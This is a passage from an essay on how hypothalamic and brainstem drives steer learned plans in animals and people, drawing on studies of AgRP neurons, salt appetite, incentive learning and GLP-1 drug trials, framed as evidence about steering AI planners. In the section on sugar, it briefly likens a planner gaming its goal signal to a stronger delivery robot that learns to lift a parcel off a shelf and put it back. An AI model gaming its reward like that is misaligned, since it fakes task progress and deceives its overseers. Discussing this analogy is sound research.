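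The same laboratory then looked for the chemical responsible. AgRP neurons release three substances that can affect feeding: the AgRP protein, GABA and neuropeptide Y (NPY). Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, blocked each one separately. Without NPY, stimulating the neurons in advance no longer affected later eating. It still did when either of the other two was blocked. The effect returned when the team restored NPY only in the AgRP neurons. They estimated that the hunger signal takes about four minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to decay.

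In a further experiment, the researchers left food in the cage and switched the light on and off every two minutes. Normal mice ate equally whether the light was on or off. Mice without NPY ate while the light was on and stopped within seconds when it went off. NPY makes the signal last between messages, so the goal system does not have to send it continuously.

NPY cannot be the only thing that keeps animals fed, because earlier studies found that mice born without it eat and weigh about the same as other mice. The AgRP protein takes hours to begin working, but it can also alter feeding for days. One small group of cells therefore influences behaviour on several timescales.

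Thirst works differently. When Chen, Lin and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in four mice while water was available, the mice licked about 508 times, compared with 3 without stimulation. Stimulating the neurons for an hour before water was available had no effect on later drinking. This agrees with the thirst recordings, in which mice returned to their sated state once the stimulating light went off. Apparently a drive can steer behavior well with or without a lasting signal, and both arrangements have evolved.

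Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, suggest another reason why eating can continue as AgRP neurons go quiet. They separate *need*, the food shortage the animal expects to have, from *motivation*, the push towards food that is within reach. Need is the current shortage plus the change the animal predicts. Motivation builds up from need:

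M(t) = ∫ [a·N(s) − leak] ds,

where N is need, a is a weighting factor, and the sum runs from the moment the animal gains access to food until time t. The animal acts when M passes a threshold. Suppose a is 1, the leak is 2 units per second and the threshold is 9. With a need of 5, motivation grows by 3 units per second and the animal moves after three seconds. With a need of 3, it takes nine seconds. Need can then fall, because food is on the way, while the motivation that has already built up keeps the animal going.

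In recordings, AgRP activity matched the model's need, and activity in a second group of hypothalamic neurons, which respond to leptin, matched its motivation. When mice set off towards food, AgRP activity fell and activity in the second group rose. When the researchers put the food out of reach, AgRP activity rose again. Although each test used only four to six mice, the last result is relevant to control. Expecting food lowers the hunger signal in advance, but at least in this test, the expectation was not enough to keep it low when the food was unavailable.

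### States that outlast their cause

The hypothalamus can also maintain a state through its own activity. When a strange male enters a male mouse's cage, cells in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus become active and can stay active for minutes after the intruder leaves, according to the review *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*. If a second intruder arrives while these cells are still active, the resident mouse is more likely to attack and attacks sooner.

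*The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that affective states such as aggression depend on something close to a *line attractor*. In a line attractor, neural activity tends to return to a line of possible states but can rest almost anywhere along it. A dimmer switch similarly stays where someone leaves it, and each position gives a different brightness. The position along the line could represent how aggressive the animal is, and the state would persist because nothing pulls the activity strongly along the line.

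The original study, *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, proposed that this attractor keeps a mouse's motive steady even though its attacks come and go. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* found similar persistent activity when mice fought and when they watched other mice fight. About 20 to 25 percent of the cells of one genetic type in this part of the hypothalamus contribute to the activity. These states may depend partly on slow chemical signals, as hunger does. In Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues' *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, the attractor behaviour disappeared when researchers used gene editing to disable receptors for such signals.

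*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes a similar pattern in female mice that tracks how receptive they are to mating. The pattern appears and disappears over days with the oestrus cycle, so a hormone can determine whether the state is available. Events during mating then move it up or down within seconds or minutes.

These findings mean that a small goal system can have its own memory and does not have to rely on the planner to store its goals. However, they depend on statistical models that researchers fit to recordings, which is why the word "approximate" usually appears in the papers. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, a 2026 review, notes that such models generally cover only parts of an emotion circuit, such as particular groups of hypothalamic cells. They leave open how the rest of the brain responds to those cells.

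### The whole-brain objection

Some neuroscientists doubt that a separate part of the brain handles bodily goals. In *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*, Katsumi, Theriault and colleagues (2022) argue that the whole brain is involved in *allostasis*, the process of anticipating the body's needs and preparing to meet them. They argue that researchers should stop trying to assign this process to a small set of regions.

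Their argument rests partly on anatomy, because areas known as limbic cortex connect directly to the hypothalamus and to the brainstem centres that regulate the heart, hormones and immune system. It also draws on brain scans of more than 500 people at rest, in which activity in limbic areas rose and fell together with activity in two large networks that span much of the cortex. On this view, the cortex predicts a shortage and helps to prevent it, rather than responding only after the hypothalamus signals one. More recently, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, used a more powerful scanner to map a system for regulating and sensing the body that includes both cortical and deeper regions.

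Researchers also dispute whether the hypothalamus has specialised centres. Stimulating different groups of its cells produces different behaviours, which suggests that it does. But when Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues recorded large numbers of its neurons (*Distributed representations of innate behaviors in the hypothalamus*), they found that the representations of innate behaviours were spread out, a pattern that does not suggest such centres. Stimulating with light makes hundreds of similar cells fire together, which may make the hypothalamus look more neatly divided than it is.

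A signal can spread throughout the brain and still have a small source. In the thirst recordings, thirst affected neurons in every region, so it would look like a whole-brain state on a scan, yet activating one small group of cells was enough to restore most of that state. Correlated activity in a scan cannot show which region is driving which. In the opposite test, on hunger, silencing AgRP neurons can make mice stop eating to the point of starvation.

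This reply refutes the claim that small groups of cells have no special influence. It does not show that they work alone, and the objection seems right that they don't. AgRP neurons respond to cues that a mouse has learned to associate with food, so information from the planner reaches the goal system within seconds. The limbic cortex also connects directly to the goal system. The brain is therefore a poor model for any design that relies on sealing the goal system off from the planner. Any evidence it provides on the fourth test is about a goal system that the planner can constantly influence but cannot easily rewrite.

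### From a mouse's next drink to a person's plans

In all the stimulation experiments above, the reward was seconds or minutes away, and the mice pursued it by eating, licking or pressing a lever. None had to give up food today to have more next month. The body also has sensors for the drives tested, unlike the desire for good standing among peers. How such a drive could attach to a learned idea is a separate problem.

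The experiments also give one drive an unusual advantage over the others. A researcher can strongly stimulate hunger neurons for an hour in an animal with little else to do, whereas a person with a plan usually has several moderate drives at once, along with promises, habits and other people's expectations. Strong stimulation can show that a group of cells is able to control behaviour, but not how much it normally contributes.

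Chen and Macosko cite case studies of people in whom electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus produced shame, despair or extreme generosity. So stimulating deep regions can affect much more than eating and drinking, and generosity could change what someone does with their savings. But these are unusual medical cases, often in patients who already had a brain disorder, and suddenly feeling despair is different from forming a new plan. An electrode can also affect nearby cells and passing nerve fibres, which makes it much harder to tell which cells caused the effect than when light is used in a mouse.

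The mouse experiments suggest that a small group of cells could make the person planning a week of meals on Sunday evening get up and look in the fridge, using everything that person knows about where the food is. No mouse experiment has tested whether the same cells would change what the person plans to cook on Thursday.

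## How innate drives attach to learned ideas and plans

A person can lie awake worrying about a debt. Their heart races because of evolutionarily old circuits that would respond in much the same way to a growl in the dark, but nothing in those circuits represents debt. The idea of debt is learned, and the cells in the cortex that represent it differ from person to person. Evolution therefore could not have wired the fear to the idea in advance. The same problem arises in explaining why people care what a colleague thinks.

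AI safety researcher Alex Turner described the problem in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). An engineer who wants an AI to value trees can expect it to learn a concept of "tree", but can't write a program before training that will find this concept in the network, because nobody knows which parts of the network will hold it or in what form. The same obstacle applies to genes and the concepts a brain learns. Genes can wire a circuit to the nerve cells that carry signals out of the retina, because those cells are in a predictable place, so they could build in a response to cute faces. By Turner's reasoning, they can't build a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, notices a sunk cost or sees another person as higher in status.

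If concepts end up in much the same place in every brain, an innate circuit could find a concept by its location. Turner argues that people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it. If that circuit were the reason people care about each other, people blind from birth would not care about others. Turner put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at about 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

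### Forecasts in a fixed format

Byrnes proposes that the innate circuits receive learned forecasts of their own reactions, without having to recognize the idea itself. For example, when someone in debt thinks of putting a holiday on a credit card, the circuits receive a forecast of their reaction.

1. The cortex produces the thought. Byrnes uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, so this one can include the beach, the card and the bill.
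2. Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls *thought assessors*, respond to the thought. He guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Most forecast one innate reaction each, such as salivating, crying or releasing the stress hormone cortisol. One forecasts how good or bad the thought is overall.
3. Fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these forecasts with their own information about pain, taste and the state of the body. They trigger reactions such as a faster heartbeat, and they produce one overall good-or-bad signal, which Byrnes calls *valence*.
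4. If valence is high, the thought persists and the person may reach for the card. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. Events later correct the predictors. If the bill makes the person's stomach turn, the brainstem sends back a signal of how strong the reaction was, and the predictor for that reaction adjusts.

The forecasts always arrive on the same connections, whatever the person has learned. The connection for "about to salivate" means the same thing in a baker and a tax inspector, although different thoughts activate it. Genes could not specify in advance which signals will represent a learned idea, so each predictor receives signals from much of the cortex and gradually gives more weight to those that help it predict. If a person has felt afraid several times while thinking about debt, the predictors of fear will come to respond to the idea of debt.

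Signals from the brainstem train these forecasts, so people can't set them at will. People can influence them only by choosing what to think about, as when an actor brings on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain.

In this model the goal system is fast enough to evaluate every thought, including plans the person never carries out. It compares options one thought at a time. If someone thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café, the second thought survives only if it scores better. Recordings from rats at a fork in a maze suggest something similar, since activity in the hippocampus represents one route and then the other.

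### When the fixed circuits accept the forecast

Most plans concern things that haven't happened yet, so the fixed circuits often have no direct evidence of whether a plan is good. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person feels cold and goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing pleasant happens, and the brainstem uses the learned forecast that the plan is good. When the sweater is on, the brainstem detects the warmth and replaces the forecast with its own assessment.

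We can write this as

v = (1 − w)·p + w·g,

where p is the learned forecast of valence, g is the fixed circuits' own verdict and v is the signal that decides whether the thought survives. The weight w is 0 when the circuits accept the forecast and 1 when they override it. Byrnes suspects that real brains often use something in between. The predictor then moves a fraction α of the way towards v:

new p = p + α(v − p).

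Suppose the forecast for the sweater is 2, its warmth is worth 8 and α is a quarter. After the first override the forecast rises to 3.5, and after the second to about 4.6. On the stairs, w is 0 and v equals p, so as long as the thought stays the same, there is no error and the predictor learns nothing. If the person remembers halfway up that the sweater is in the wash, the forecast drops, and the predictor adjusts its earlier, higher forecast toward the new one. AI researchers call this temporal-difference learning.

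Byrnes's predictor estimates only the next verdict, whenever it arrives, and not a running total as the delivery robot's value function does. He points out that people don't remember a stubbed toe that hurt for forty seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for twenty.

The fixed circuits can override the overall estimate when they sense something directly, such as pain or the taste of food. They can also override it when one of the other forecasts matters more, for instance when an animal that badly needs salt is about to taste some.

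The goal system has less control when it accepts the predictor's forecast. A reader asked Byrnes whether all the information that guides thinking then comes from the learned part of the brain, and he replied that it basically does. The goal system is like an outer control loop that relies on an inner loop to report the inner loop's speed. Over a plan that takes months, it steers mainly through what the predictor learned from earlier overrides. If the predictor learned the wrong thing, it isn't corrected until something goes wrong that the brainstem can detect.

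### From a bite of cake to a phone call

Byrnes traces how one drive leads to a plan, using the example of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cream cake. Before the first bite, the eater's cortex already has a concept of the cake, and the predictors forecast a mild reaction. When the eater takes a bite, signals from the taste buds go to both the cortex and the brainstem, and the brainstem's fixed circuits respond far more strongly than the predictors had forecast. This response corrects the predictors, so from then on, just thinking about eating prinsesstårta produces a high forecast.

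Two years later the person thinks of the cake. Byrnes suggests that the predictors learned early in life that idle thoughts of a thing often come before plans to get it, which often come before getting it. Each step closer to the real cake therefore scores a little higher. Valence rises when the cortex moves from daydreaming to a possible plan, so the plan persists, and valence falls if the cortex returns to daydreaming. Eventually the person phones a bakery, although no innate circuit represents phones or bakeries.

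One reader objected that a vivid daydream about eating cake should activate that idea more than looking up a cash machine on the way to buy eggs for a cake, yet only the errand leads to cake. Byrnes replied that people can tell a fantasy from a real plan, so some signal in the cortex must mark the difference, and the predictors can learn to use it. This is plausible, but Byrnes describes what the brain must do more than how it does it, and he admits that he has no rigorous model of this step.

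*Social agency* offers a different reading of the same example, in which the person has only learned from other people to associate thinking of food with ordering it, and isn't planning at all. Closing the bakery could help distinguish the two readings. Someone acting on the association would call the same number again, while a planner would find another shop or a recipe. People often find an alternative, which favours Byrnes's reading, although plenty of everyday ordering is probably habit.

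In this model, the body's present state can also influence a plan it has nothing to do with. Byrnes describes someone who feels sick while calling to order a cake for next week. The person knows that the nausea will pass, but the call still feels unpleasant because a predictor weakly forecasts eating, and the fixed circuits react to that forecast according to the body's present state. The person can still place the order if the overall forecast is high enough.

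### Rats that sought what had disgusted them

If fixed circuits can override a learned estimate, an animal should be able to want something it has only ever learned to avoid. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with twelve rats. A lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube released water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

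After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without salt water. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down over 1,000 percent more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and mostly ignored the third. Several days later, with their sodium restored, they partly returned to disliking the salt lever.

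The rats had only ever found such strong salt disgusting, so they could not have learned the attraction from reward. Robinson and Berridge presented the result as a challenge to a common view in addiction research, that craving for a thing comes from its past rewarding effects. They add that learning may have contributed in one way, since the rats were already attracted to the metal sugar lever and may have found it easier to treat another metal lever the same way.

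Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in separate rats. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower striatum, the lever and the sodium shortage together raised Fos by 1,700 percent compared with normal rats. The shortage alone had smaller effects in fewer regions. With only 21 rats across four conditions, these estimates are rough.

To explain the reversal, they use a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, the pull of a cue is

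Ṽ = (r + log κ) + γV,

where r is the learned value of the cue, V is the value of what follows it, γ is the discount factor from reinforcement learning, and κ represents the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If we ignore the last term and set r at −2, the cue repels. If κ rises to 50, its natural logarithm is about 3.9, and the pull becomes +1.9. Multiplying by κ would not have worked, because −2 times any positive number is still negative.

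However, a κ that applied to every cue should have made the third lever attractive too. The formula doesn't explain how the brain matches a lack of sodium to the one lever that predicts salt, but Byrnes's model does. In his model, a predictor forecasts the taste of salt when the salt lever appears, and an innate rule gives that forecast negative valence if the rat has enough salt and positive valence if it doesn't. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* provides related evidence from dopamine neurons, whose activity fell below baseline when normal rats tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. This shows that the response to the taste reverses, although the rats in Robinson and Berridge's test responded before tasting anything.

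### Rats that had to taste first

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that other drives don't influence learned actions so easily. In earlier work by Dickinson and Dawson, hungry rats learned to press a lever for either sugar water or food pellets, and to pull a chain for the other. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, the action that had earned sugar water was the sensible choice, but they favoured it only if they had already consumed both rewards while thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson called this process *incentive learning*.

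*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) looked for the same effect when thirst was reduced. The first two experiments used 32 rats and two flavoured solutions. Half the rats tasted their solution in three half-hour sessions while thirsty, and half did so after drinking as much water as they liked. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the test, half of the rats had unlimited water. The lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew.

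| State when first tasting | State at test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Sated | 40% |

Only the last group pressed reliably less than the others. The differences among the first three groups, including the 107 percent figure, could be chance. The rats in the third row were no longer thirsty but still pressed the lever for a drink as if they were. Once the lever produced the solution again, sated rats pressed somewhat less than thirsty ones relative to their training rate, so satiety did make the drink less rewarding.

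Here behaviour didn't change when the goal signal did. The salt-starved rats resemble the version of the delivery robot that scores each imagined route by the current reward rule, and the sated rats resemble the version that has only its old training. Three short tastings in the right state were enough for the drive to control lever pressing.

### Seconds and steps

In 2024 Byrnes proposed that the two results come from different routes through the same system. In the salt experiment, an innate rule acted on a forecast of a specific taste. In the thirst experiments, the rats relied on the predictor of overall valence, whose output depends on how well similar thoughts turned out in the past. That predictor can account for satiety only if the rat has tasted the drink while sated.

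He thinks timing largely determines which route works. Forecasts of specific bodily reactions fade within seconds or after a step or two, while overall valence carries back to much earlier steps. Someone whose crush wants them to get a job before they start dating may work hard on a cover letter, but their heart doesn't race when they press spell-check. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived the moment it withdrew. In the thirst experiments, by contrast, a rat had to press the lever, go to the drink dispenser and push through a flap.

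An accidental result from Balleine's study of hunger supports this. Rats that had trained hungry and never eaten the pellets while full kept pressing the lever when full, but they didn't go through the flap to the food. Rats that had trained full pressed slowly when hungry but often went through the flap. The change in hunger controlled whether the rats went through the flap, but not how much they pressed the lever beforehand. The smell of food at the flap might explain this difference, but a later experiment tested delay directly and again found that incentive learning matters more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

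The danger of lacking salt can't explain the difference by itself. Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier studies, rats newly short of salt also failed to perform actions that would obtain it until they had tasted it while short of it.

In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, rats pressed a lever more when they first became short of salt, whether or not pressing had ever produced salt. In a simplified version of the design, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats the lever opened the salt door and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door and the salt door opened by itself. When the researchers later made the rats short of salt and sealed both doors, the two groups pressed equally often. The extra pressing looks at first like evidence against Byrnes, because the drink was several steps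 away. But he suggests that the cage itself led the rats to expect salt, and that the resulting motivation went into whatever action came to mind. If he is right, a drive can energise a planner without steering it.

Explanations other than Byrnes's remain possible. Robinson and Berridge think the effect depends on a distinctive cue that can itself become attractive, as the salt lever did. Byrnes also concedes that the rats may have been slightly short of salt before and may have generalised from that. A sharper test would vary the delay between the lever and the salt. If Byrnes is right, the sudden attraction should be weaker after longer delays, provided the rats still learn to avoid the lever in the first place.

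The timing rule probably holds less strictly for people. Dickinson once got sick from too much wine on a day when he had also eaten watermelon. The next morning he set out to buy another, and felt nauseous only when he could see the fruit. This fits the rule, but Byrnes noted in January 2026 that after such an experience, even the distant idea of watermelon can make the stomach churn. Some bodily forecasts therefore seem to reach further in humans than in rats.

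### Many teaching signals

Byrnes's model needs a separate correction for each kind of prediction. A single reward signal could not indicate that the salivation prediction was wrong and the fear prediction was right. In *Dopamine supervised learning in mammals and fruit flies*, Byrnes proposes that different dopamine neurons carry many of these corrections. For example, if a mouthful is salty, the brainstem can signal that the animal should already have been salivating.

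He calls the evidence for this arrangement crystal-clear in fruit flies, but says he has no very solid case in mammals. The last common ancestor of flies and mammals lived about 600 million years ago, so similar circuits could have evolved separately. One hint in mammals is that certain dopamine neurons fire in bursts when something bad happens. This makes sense if those neurons train predictors of freezing or stress, but would be strange if dopamine only signalled unexpected reward.

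The fly's teaching signals may also not match its forecasts one to one. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar modelled the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning and memory, to explain why its dopamine neurons respond to novelty, movement and internal state as well as reward. In their model, the familiar signal for unexpected reward is a pattern spread across the whole population of these neurons.

Songbirds provide another case. When a zebra finch hears noise over a syllable it is singing, dopamine neurons connected to its song-learning circuit fire less, and they fire more when an expected burst of noise doesn't come. No food or drink is involved, so this signal appears to track the quality of the song itself. An essay in Asterisk describes a broader idea, which its author first proposed in 2016, that evolution probably built many specific training goals for different parts of the cortex.

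### What each view predicts in a new situation

Turner and Byrnes both deny that genes can point directly at a learned concept, and both give innate rewards an important role. According to *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Turner developed in 2022, people's values grow out of what their reward systems reinforced earlier in life. The disagreement that matters for steering is over how much influence the innate circuits keep once those values have formed.

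Several replies to Turner's essay argue that genes have more indirect access than he allows. One commenter pointed out that bodies regulated hunger, danger and reproduction long before complex brains evolved. A newer brain can sense those bodily states, so genes can specify goals in terms of them, and the brain can learn which objects matter. Another commenter proposed that a crude innate detector can train a precise learned one. For example, a newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees and soon learns to recognise it in detail. That thing is usually its mother, but if a person is there instead, the duckling follows the person. The innate detector guides learning well as long as the new situation resembles the one in which it evolved.

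*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory on the basis of behaviour genetics. Heritable values would rule out a theory in which only experience matters, but Turner can accept them, because genes could affect a person's values by changing how strong innate rewards are or how fast the person learns. A commenter on the essay estimated that describing the innate reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants might take millions or billions. Humans have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections in the brain, so most of that detail has to come from learning.

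Byrnes's model predicts that if a drive changes in a way the animal has never experienced, its attitude to a cue near the outcome can reverse at once, as long as a predictor forecasts the relevant sensation. Longer plans should still follow the old estimates until the animal experiences the outcome in its new state. How well those plans then transfer depends on what seems similar to the animal. When other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, the rats adjusted immediately. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that the weaker solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had often drunk while thirsty.

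In shard theory, the history of reward matters more. Two people with identical drives could react differently to the same new job if one had learned to value a colleague's approval and the other to value being right. A later change in reward would alter their values only gradually, through new experience.

The salt experiment is hard to explain by reward history alone, because the rats wanted the lever before it had ever brought them anything good. But it does not refute Turner, because taste is exactly the kind of signal that genes can access. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on an idea like debt, which would require knowing which innate reactions have become attached to the idea. Byrnes regards working out the innate circuits behind social concerns, such as a colleague's good opinion, as an unsolved problem.

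## Where drives hold, misfire or seem to be overruled

Caribou time their seasonal migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow when it gets warm enough. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Chen and Macosko use this example in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. The drive controls the caribou as firmly as ever, but it no longer matches their migration to the growth of their food, which is what it evolved to do.

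A prisoner on hunger strike doesn't eat, even though he is starving and his hunger is working properly, pushing him towards food. Unlike the caribou, which do exactly what their drive pushes them to do, he seems to have a planner that overrides his goal system.

### Sugar, contraception and alcohol

For most of human history, very sweet food was scarce and usually worth eating. The brainstem receives signals from the taste buds, but it has no sensor for tooth decay or for next year's weight. Factories now produce sugar cheaply, so people can eat sweet food at every meal. Someone who craves biscuits late at night uses learned knowledge to get them, such as which shop is still open. The planning follows the drive, so the drive passes the first test even though the person's health suffers.

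The planner also helped create this problem. People built sugar refineries because they liked sugar. A capable enough planner can change its surroundings until the goal signal no longer tracks what it used to, much as the stronger delivery robot learns to lift a parcel off the shelf and put it back.

People who use contraception satisfy a sexual drive that evolved because it led to children, while deliberately preventing that result. Unlike the biscuit eater, they usually lose nothing they care about. Whether a drive has misfired therefore depends on whether we judge it by what it evolved for or by what the person wants.

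Addictive drugs can act directly on the brain's chemistry, without the senses detecting anything useful, and they make the two kinds of failure hard to separate. A heavy drinker may plan his evening around the pub and spend the next morning looking for a clinic to help him stop. Remembering that the last drink made him miserable may not stop him from wanting another, if craving works as it did in the salt-starved rats, which suddenly wanted something that had only ever disgusted them.

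### Two readings of a hunger strike

People usually see a hunger strike as reason overruling a drive. Byrnes attributes a version of this view to the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, in which people's considered goals belong to the learning part of the brain and their unwelcome urges to the older part. If this is right, a clever enough planner can develop its own goals and ignore the goal system, which would make it harder to steer.

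Byrnes thinks that both of the hunger striker's desires come from innate drives. Hunger makes food attractive, while social drives such as pride make freedom worth starving for. His main argument starts by asking why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. Any answer appeals to something else he cares about, which raises the same question again. Eventually something has to just feel good or bad, and Byrnes says that requires an innate drive. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which he says would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice.

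One objection is that foresight seems to serve only one side of some conflicts between desires. When someone is both hungry and sleepy, the stronger feeling usually decides what they do. But a hunger striker may take a public vow or ask friends not to bring him food, and nobody takes a public vow to give in and eat. This is odd if both desires come from equally short-sighted circuits. Byrnes replies that a person can't make such a commitment without thinking about himself, and that people strongly associate thoughts of themselves with how they look to others. Those thoughts trigger pride, so plans about oneself tend to favour the social drives. The same explanation could cover a monk's vow of celibacy. The answer is ingenious, but it relies on social circuits that are still unexplained, and Byrnes has rewritten this part of his account several times, most recently in June 2026.

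The argument from asking why is also weaker than it seems, because it concerns where a desire came from, while steering concerns what would happen if the drive changed now. In the thirst experiments, some rats kept pressing a lever for a drink after they had stopped being thirsty. A hunger striker's devotion to freedom could likewise have begun with pride but no longer depend on it. Byrnes would then be right about its origin, but a learned value would still be overruling hunger without any drive behind it.

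Weakening the hunger striker's social drives, while leaving his hunger and beliefs as they are, would help show which reading is right. Byrnes's account predicts that the strike would lose its appeal. If reason controls his behavior, he should carry on, because his reasons haven't changed. Making him hungrier would not settle the question, because both readings predict that he would find it harder to continue. Giving him what he is asking for would not settle it either, because both predict that he would then eat.

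A prisoner who goes on hunger strike in secret, expecting that nobody will find out, comes close to this test. But he can still imagine people admiring him, and in Byrnes's model that might be enough to trigger pride. A drug that made people care less about others' opinions would provide a better test. Researchers could give it to volunteers who were fasting for a cause, and check that it worked by measuring some unrelated social behaviour. They would have to wait before judging the result, because in Byrnes's model a long plan can run on old estimates for a while after the drive has changed.

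Activating hunger neurons in fed mice sometimes overrides social needs, fear and thirst, but not always, according to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. Strong hunger can therefore lose to another drive without any political motive, so not eating isn't in itself a sign of reasoning.

A study of decision-making hints at why foresight favours the strike. In *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, van Swieten and Manohar found that hungry people relied more on a simple system that repeats whatever has brought rewards. Hunger did not improve choices that depended on a model of the world. If this holds generally, hunger may have little influence on the part of the mind that makes vows. The result fits either reading of the strike, but it is some evidence against the claim that hunger steers plans as well as habits.

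### Turning a drive down with a drug

The missing experiment on pride has a rough equivalent for appetite. Doctors treat diabetes and obesity with drugs that mimic GLP-1, a hormone made by the gut and some brain areas. These drugs are much less precise than a light aimed at 800 neurons, because they also affect the stomach, but they let researchers change a drive in people and see what else changes.

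Martin, Carmichael and colleagues (2025), in *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, randomly assigned 114 adults to six weeks of tirzepatide, a placebo or an older drug. Tirzepatide imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. At the start, the tirzepatide and placebo groups both ate around 900 kilocalories at a lunch where they could eat as much as they liked. After three weeks, the tirzepatide group ate 523 kilocalories less than at the start, and the placebo group ate 11 more. By week six, the gap between the two groups had grown to 686 kilocalories.

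In a placebo-controlled trial of tirzepatide, the drug reduced cravings for sweets, starches and fast food, but not for fruit and vegetables. Scores for deliberate restraint did not differ reliably between tirzepatide and placebo. This suggests that people ate less because they wanted less, not because they tried harder to resist, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest increase in restraint. Several of the researchers worked for Eli Lilly, which makes the drug.

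Alcohol is a more interesting case, because doctors did not design these drugs to affect drinking. The first randomised trial of such a drug in people with alcohol use disorder tested exenatide, an early GLP-1 drug, for 26 weeks. Only 58 of the 127 patients finished, according to the review *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Overall, the drug did not reduce heavy drinking.

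Results with semaglutide, a newer drug, have been better. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 people who were not trying to cut down their drinking. In a laboratory session, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink, paid them to put off drinking for up to 50 minutes, and then gave them two hours to drink as they pleased. Semaglutide did not change how long people delayed drinking or whether they drank at all, but among the 25 people with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less. Outside the laboratory, people on the drug had fewer drinks on the days they drank and felt less craving, but they drank on as many days.

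In a larger trial in Copenhagen, *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) treated 108 people with obesity who were seeking help with their drinking. For 26 weeks, everyone was offered talking therapy, and half also received semaglutide. At the start, participants drank heavily (at least 60 grams of alcohol a day for men or 48 for women) on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide, to about 5 days a month, and by 26.4 points with the placebo, to about 9. After adjusting for where each person started, the researchers estimated the drug's effect at 13.7 points, or about four days a month.

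NIH's official summary, *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), describes the change as a 41.1 percent reduction. This understates it, because a fall of 41.1 percentage points from a starting level of 57 percent is a reduction of about 72 percent. But people probably overstated how much they had cut down. The placebo group also reported drinking much less, yet a blood marker of drinking did not change on average in that group. The marker did fall in the semaglutide group.

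It isn't clear that semaglutide worked by reducing the desire for alcohol. In the Copenhagen trial, 57 percent of people on the drug reported nausea, compared with 7 percent on placebo. Klausen and colleagues doubt that nausea explains the result, because the symptoms were mostly temporary. They could not rule out weight loss as the cause, because nearly everyone on the drug lost weight and those who lost more tended to cut their heavy drinking more.

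An eight-week trial of semaglutide pills in 50 people counts somewhat against the weight explanation. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports that heavy drinking days fell although the two groups did not differ in weight change. But the trial missed its main target, which was to reduce the craving people felt when shown alcohol-related cues. People on the placebo were also more likely than those on the drug to guess correctly which they were taking, so expectations may have affected what they reported.

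Across the semaglutide trials, the drug had a clearer effect on how much people drank in a day than on whether they drank. In the Copenhagen trial, the increase in days without alcohol was only borderline. A bodily signal may have most influence close to the reward, as with Balleine's rats. If so, turning down a drive would change how much someone drinks at a bar more than whether they go there.

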